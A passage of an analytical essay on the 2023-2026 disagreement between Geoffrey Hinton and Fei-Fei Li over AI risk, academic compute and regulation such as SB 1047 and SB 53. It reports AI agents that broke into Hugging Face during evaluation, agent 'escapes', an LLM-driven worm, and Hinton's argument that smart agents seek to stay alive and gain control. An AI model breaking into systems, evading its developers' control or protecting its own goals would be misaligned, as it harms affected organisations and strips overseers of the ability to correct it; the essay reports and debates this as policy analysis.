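or about 26 days, provided that everyone else at the university stopped using the machine. So one university could have trained GPT-3. But outside estimates for GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT when Li spoke, are around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would have kept the Florida machine busy for four and a half years. Li exaggerated a little about what all the universities could do together, perhaps, but she was right that the leading models were out of reach for any one of them.

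Her remedy was a national research cloud, a pool of computing power and data that the government would pay for and academics could apply to use. Stanford's institute had campaigned for one, and a bill to create it, the CREATE AI Act, was then before Congress. A federal task force had estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024, using computing power and other resources from government agencies and from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and supporters in the House reintroduced it in March.

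The pilot helped some researchers but did not close the gap. In May 2025 Li described the American system as a relay race in which universities do the basic science and pass the baton to industry. In PBS's *Fei-Fei Li* (2025), she complained that the chips were "not in universities", that data rarely were, and that much of the talent went only to companies. She told Nuwer (2026), in *Fei-Fei Li*, that concentrating all three in private hands was "not sustainable in the long term". In September 2026 the chipmaker AMD agreed to pay $8.2 billion in stock for World Labs, which Li had co-founded two years earlier. That was about three times what the task force wanted for the whole country's research cloud.

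Academics do not need a leading model for everything. A graduate student from Guelph working on AI for agriculture asked what to do without the money to train one. The first answer, apparently Hinton's, was to take a model with published weights and train it a little further on farming data, which costs far less. Li called this pragmatic "for now". She said universities could also get data that companies couldn't, because people still trusted the public sector. But academics who work this way depend on companies continuing to publish weights, and cannot study how a leading model develops during its original training.

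### Rules for products or rules for laboratories

Li thought governments should fund public research as well as restrict AI. She wanted them to open up the data they already held on forest fires, wildlife, traffic and climate, and to listen to people in farming and education as well as "big tech and celebrity startups". She wanted regulation to apply "where rubber meets the road", at the point where a product or service reaches people in medicine, food, finance or transport. Agencies already regulate these fields, and she preferred that governments give them more power and update their rules rather than spend years designing a new framework that might turn out to be wrong.

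Li made the same case in 2025, using the Food and Drug Administration and car safety as examples. People responded to car deaths with seat belts and speed limits rather than by closing Ford. She wanted governments to encourage "upstream" research and add guardrails as the technology came closer to consumers.

There are good reasons to regulate AI according to how it is used. The same language model can suggest recipes or drug doses, and a mistake about a dose is much worse. A medical regulator knows what a dangerous dose is and can demand trials, whereas an official who inspects the model before anyone has decided how to use it has to guess at the risks. Existing agencies also have inspectors, courts that back them and powers they can use immediately. A student who trains a small model for research has no product, and so has no paperwork to file.

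But some dangers arise before there is a product. OpenAI was still evaluating the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so a rule about products would not have covered them. Hinton called such escapes "scary" in August 2026, and said that AI systems were "doing things people did not intend them to do". He also described an experimental computer worm from the University of Toronto that uses a language model to look for new security flaws as it spreads. A criminal could build something similar from published model weights without selling anything. If Hinton is right about a much smarter system seeking control, it could do so from inside the laboratory, without its developer having asked a regulator to approve it.

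Li could answer that a company whose agents break into another company already faces lawsuits and perhaps prosecution. This gives developers a reason to be careful, but legal penalties mostly come after the damage. Waiting until then is tolerable with cars, because each crash harms few people and engineers can learn from it, but it would be no use after a permanent loss of control.

Li's example of the Food and Drug Administration supports stricter rules than she asked for. An American company needs the agency's permission before it gives a new drug to its first human volunteers, usually years before it has anything to sell. An equivalent for AI would require outside approval only for specific dangerous steps, such as letting a highly capable agent run with access to the internet. Li preferred to rely on existing agencies, but none of those she mentioned supervises work inside AI laboratories,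 so it remains unclear who should give that approval.

Li's worry about burdening universities could also be eased by regulating only models as large as the leading ones, if no university can train a model of that size. The indirect effect on universities is harder to avoid, because a company held responsible for what others do with its weights may stop publishing them, leaving the student in Guelph without a model to work with. Li pressed this objection in 2024, when California legislators proposed rules for the developers of the largest models.

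## How the disagreement developed from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Hinton and Li took opposite sides on California's SB 1047, a bill introduced by state senator Scott Wiener that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Hinton wanted it to become law, while Li wanted legislators to start again. The bill mattered well beyond California because most leading American developers have their headquarters there.

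### SB 1047

The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and needed more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about five times what outsiders estimated for GPT-4. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, protect the weights from theft and remain able to shut the model down. Fortune (2024) reported in July that the bill also required annual audits and banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon, a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage, or an equally serious crime by a model acting with little human supervision. Most of these were catastrophic risks in Li's sense, so people could support the bill without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

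On 6 August, Li (2024) argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* that the bill would hurt universities, the public sector and small companies, which were already at a disadvantage to the technology giants. She wrote that the bill would make developers liable for misuse of their models, although they could not predict every use. The required "kill switch" would make programmers afraid to build on published models that someone might later turn off. Universities would lose models to study, and might come under the bill themselves if governments gave them enough money to train a large one. She also called the cost threshold arbitrary and complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes.

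The kill-switch objection was weak. Legislators had limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer", as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted, so no company would have had to switch off a copy on a student's computer. The worry about universities was also weak, because a university that could spend $100 million training a single model could afford to write a safety plan. Li was right that the bill did nothing about deepfakes, but California was addressing those in separate bills, and the governor signed several of them that September.

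Li's argument about liability was stronger. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in an open letter that developers would not have to predict every use. They would only need reasonable safeguards against a few severe harms, he wrote, and companies had already promised much of this voluntarily. His reply answers Li's complaint as she worded it, but not the underlying problem that the duty would have fallen more heavily on open models. A company that publishes its weights cannot watch for misuse or cut off a user, as a company that keeps them private can.

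Hinton publicly supported the bill the day after Li's article appeared. In a letter to California's leaders, he, Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. In a separate statement, Hinton asked for "legislation with real teeth".

Li's article had more influence in Washington. Eight members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and Fortune (2024) quoted Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, calling it "well-intentioned but ill informed". The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *With Newsom’s veto, big tech beats democracy*, pointed out that Pelosi and the others had relied prominently on Li, and that nobody had mentioned her billion-dollar start-up or its backer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm was campaigning against the bill, so readers should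 have been told about the connection. But in Toronto, before the start-up existed, Li had argued for university research and for regulation at the point of use.

Both houses passed the bill in August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting, an objection close to Li's own principle. The same day, he announced that Li would help the state develop an alternative.

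### The California report and SB 53

Li led this work with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their group published a draft of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version in June. The report took no position on any bill. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, let outsiders test their models and report serious incidents. It also recommended legal protection for whistleblowers. These measures apply to the laboratories, which regulation at the point of use would not have covered.

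In the draft, Li's group wrote that policymakers should consider not only harms that had already happened but also simulations, adversarial tests and historical experience. This was surprising because a month earlier, before an AI summit in Paris, Li had told governments to base policy on "science, not science fiction". The group argued that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. They were uncertain whether the people who warned of the most extreme risks were right, but wrote that if they were, the costs of inaction were "extremely high".

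That last sentence is close to Hinton's view. The report brought Li closer to him on what governments should regulate, since she put her name to duties on developers. There is much less sign that it changed her mind about the risk of extinction. A group report is weak evidence of what one of its leaders believes, and in her later talks she again warned about exaggeration.

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, exactly a year after vetoing the first, and it took effect in January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and it lists a model evading its developer's control as one cause. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days and assess the risks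 of models they use only internally.

The law follows the report closely on disclosure, incidents and whistleblowers. It is weaker on outside testing, because companies only have to disclose how far they use it. It leaves out the two things Li had attacked most strongly, a kill switch and new liability for what other people do with a model. It also provides for initial planning of a public computing cloud, which she had long wanted, though SB 1047 had included that as well. The maximum fine is small, at $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered.

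### "Maternal instincts"

In Toronto Hinton had no method for making AI safe, but in August 2025 he proposed one at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported his argument that any smart AI agent will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. Most of Silicon Valley hoped to keep such systems submissive. Hinton thought this would fail, because a much smarter system could control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. He knew of only one case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother. He therefore argued that developers should give AI "maternal instincts", so that it would still care about people once it was more powerful than they were.

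A system that can rewrite its own code might remove its maternal instinct. Hinton told Zhao that it would not want to, just as most mothers would never turn off theirs to make life easier, because they know their child would suffer. His argument is that an AI would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already had. This reasoning is sound, but it also means that an AI with slightly wrong goals would protect them, so developers would have to get the instinct right before the system became too capable to correct.

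In *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity*, zhangxinyue (2025) reported that Hinton admitted the technical details of how to do this were unclear and urged researchers to start work immediately. He also said only that "most" caring AIs would keep the instinct, which is not very reassuring if a single exception could do enormous harm.

In a critique that TechCentral summarised, the philosopher Paul Thagard objected that maternal care depends on a chemistry and physiology that computers lack. He argued that a machine could at best simulate caring, and might stop when its incentives changed. Whether the machine feels anything matters less than Thagard suggests, since a simulation that never failed would keep people just as safe. His point about incentives is harder to answer, because developers would need to know how the system would behave in situations they could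 not safely test.

Li rejected the idea the next day in a separate session at the same conference. In a CNN interview carried by ABC 17 News, she said she respectfully disagreed with Hinton, a longtime friend. "I think that's the wrong way to frame it," she said on stage, and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. She added that nobody should be asked, or choose, to give up their dignity because a tool is powerful.

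Hinton compared people to a baby and AI to its mother. A baby can get its mother out of bed at three in the morning, but she decides where it lives, what it eats and nearly everything else. People in the baby's position might be safe and well looked after, but they would no longer run their own affairs. Hinton accepted that because he thought the alternative was worse: "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." Li would not accept it, but she didn't explain how people could keep their power to decide once machines were much smarter than they were. If Hinton is right that machines will become that much smarter, the outcome she prefers may not be possible.

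### Toronto again, then Las Vegas

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. Hinton was one of the first to sign. He had considered a halt completely unrealistic in 2023, so signing the statement was a change of position, although it covered only superintelligence, not AI as a whole.

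He and Li spoke together in Toronto the next day. University of Toronto's *2025-26 Neil Graham Lecture in Science* (2025) lists the conversation as the keynote of the conference "Who's Afraid of AI?" at Hart House Theatre. According to the University of Toronto's *How should we live with AI?*, Hinton now suggested that a maternal AI could also protect people from systems that did not care about them. This partly answers the problem of exceptions, if the caring systems are at least as powerful as the others. Li disliked the conference's question. She said people should ask "what can we do with AI?" instead of discussing what they feared, and she was especially hopeful about teaching. The university's summary of the talk was that living with AI mattered more than controlling it. That fits Hinton's proposal much better than Li's views, since she has never suggested that people should give up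 control.

They next shared a stage on 5 August 2026, again at Ai4, with Andrew Ng, a former head of Google Brain and co-founder of the online education company Coursera. Hinton remarked during the discussion that it should be clear they did not all agree. Ng argued that leading laboratories were spreading fear to get laws against models with published weights. Hinton agreed that companies had mixed motives but still thought there was "a lot to worry about".

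Hinton could by then point to that summer's escapes by AI agents, whereas in 2023 he had only hypotheses. The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology's risk to jobs* quotes his estimate that AI would be smarter than people at everything within "the next few to 20 years", and "probably less".

Li acknowledged the security risks, but she was more worried about how people talked about them. "The public discourse of AI has gotten so extreme," she said, repeating her call for science instead of science fiction. She had made a milder complaint in Toronto, asking researchers not to exaggerate to policymakers. By 2026 she was objecting to utopian promises as well as predictions of doom, and thought journalists were making matters worse. Her call for science is reasonable, but it doesn't settle which claims are fiction, since the Hugging Face breach would have sounded like science fiction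 in 2023.

They also disagreed about whether AI is a tool. Li told the audience that it was "a rapidly evolving tool", while Hinton had been calling AI systems "beings" that people were creating. In May, he told a New York audience that competition between bands of our ancestors had made humans loyal to their own group and nasty to others (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). He feared that the race between companies would likewise produce AI that was not nice to people. This partly takes back the hope he expressed in 2023 that AI might be kinder than humans because it had not evolved by competing.

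Marcus answered that language models are "interactive fiction", trained to predict what real beings would say. Lichtenberg thought that much of the urgency would disappear if Hinton were wrong that these models are beings. But Hinton's argument about control also applies to software that isn't conscious.

Hinton complained that the industry had spent a lot of money persuading people that developing AI was the accelerator and regulation the brake. He thought regulation was the steering wheel. He had used the same image in Geneva in April, when he said that a car without brakes was in trouble on a hill, but a car without a steering wheel was in even more trouble (Okic, 2026, *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer*). This is a good reply to the claim that all regulation slows progress, but he must want more than steering, since he had also signed a call to stop the development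 of superintelligence.

*AI Legends*, an account by the property consultancy WAV Group, reports that in Las Vegas Hinton wanted companies at least to test powerful systems before releasing them and give the government the results. Li said nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, and still preferred targeted rules for particular fields. They differ fairly little here, because her California group had already recommended more disclosure and outside testing. However, Hinton would make tests compulsory for the model itself, whatever anyone later used it for.

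Li also returned to her nuclear comparison, this time to argue that "open" and "closed" were too crude for AI. In 2023 she had used it to reassure people that society could step in along the way. The California group's example of the unexploded bomb instead supports acting before the harm is visible.

### Their positions in November 2026

Hinton's warnings became more urgent in the autumn. After a closed meeting at the US Capitol on 16 September, he said there was perhaps a year left to set limits on AI, according to Fourlis's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026) reported that in October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

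In November Hinton introduced Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Hinton had attended the lectures a year earlier, although *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) calls them inaugural. Christiano saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Hinton said that being intelligent was very different from "wanting what we want", and compared human supervision of a much smarter AI to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult.

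Some newspapers then attributed Christiano's dates to Hinton. A Danish headline reported the Nobel laureate as warning that AI would kill everyone in three years. The article itself, *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026), quotes him more carefully. Hinton had been saying that AI might become smarter than people within ten years, then heard Christiano say it might happen within 18 months. He found that frightening, but that does not mean he adopted the estimate. His own forecast had shortened more slowly. In August 2025 he had said five to twenty years, after once thinking it was thirty to fifty. Lichtenberg reported Hinton's estimate of the chance of human extinction within 30 years as 10% to 20%. Hinton has never shown a calculation behind those numbers, so they are best read as a statement of how worried he is.

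On 13 November Hinton addressed the leaders of the European Union in Dublin, at their first summit devoted to AI. Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) confirms that he took part, alongside Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral. Burne (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*, reported his warning about what would happen if people could not control AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, described an agenda that put competitiveness first and a budget dispute that was holding up the bloc's plan for seven giant data centres. A week later Hinton told Channel 4 News that an AI "Chernobyl" was coming, according to Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. An accident on that scale would be a catastrophe in Li's sense but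 would fall far short of extinction.

Li spent the autumn on other subjects. In a podcast transcribed in October by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 as *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026), she asked people to stop saying that AI would "replace" humans and to think of it as enhancing them. She said AI was a means to a good society in which everyone could flourish. In another interview that month, published in Chinese by 虎嗅网 as *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026), she said that higher productivity did not automatically bring shared prosperity, and that it pained her most to see teachers left behind. She wanted lawyers, ethicists and policymakers to work with engineers on defences against deepfakes.

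By then Li was about to join AMD, one of the world's largest chipmakers. The company completed its purchase of World Labs on 16 November, as Gioino reported, and Li became AMD's executive vice president and chief scientist, reporting to the chief executive, Lisa Su. AMD sells the chips that developers use to train and run AI models, so it would lose business if governments severely restricted development.

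Hinton has also made money from AI. Google paid a reported $44 million for his start-up, DNNresearch. Radical Ventures, in which he had invested, was one of the main early backers of World Labs, so he may have gained a little from Li's deal with AMD.

Li and Su appeared together at a robotics conference a few days before the purchase closed. Both called for public-sector researchers to have more computing power to evaluate AI and tell the public what it was doing, according to 凤凰网's *547亿元收购后首次同台！李飞飞对话苏姿丰，详解统一世界模型Atlas* (2026). That would suit AMD, which could supply the chips, but Li had no chips to sell when she asked for the same thing in Toronto three years earlier.
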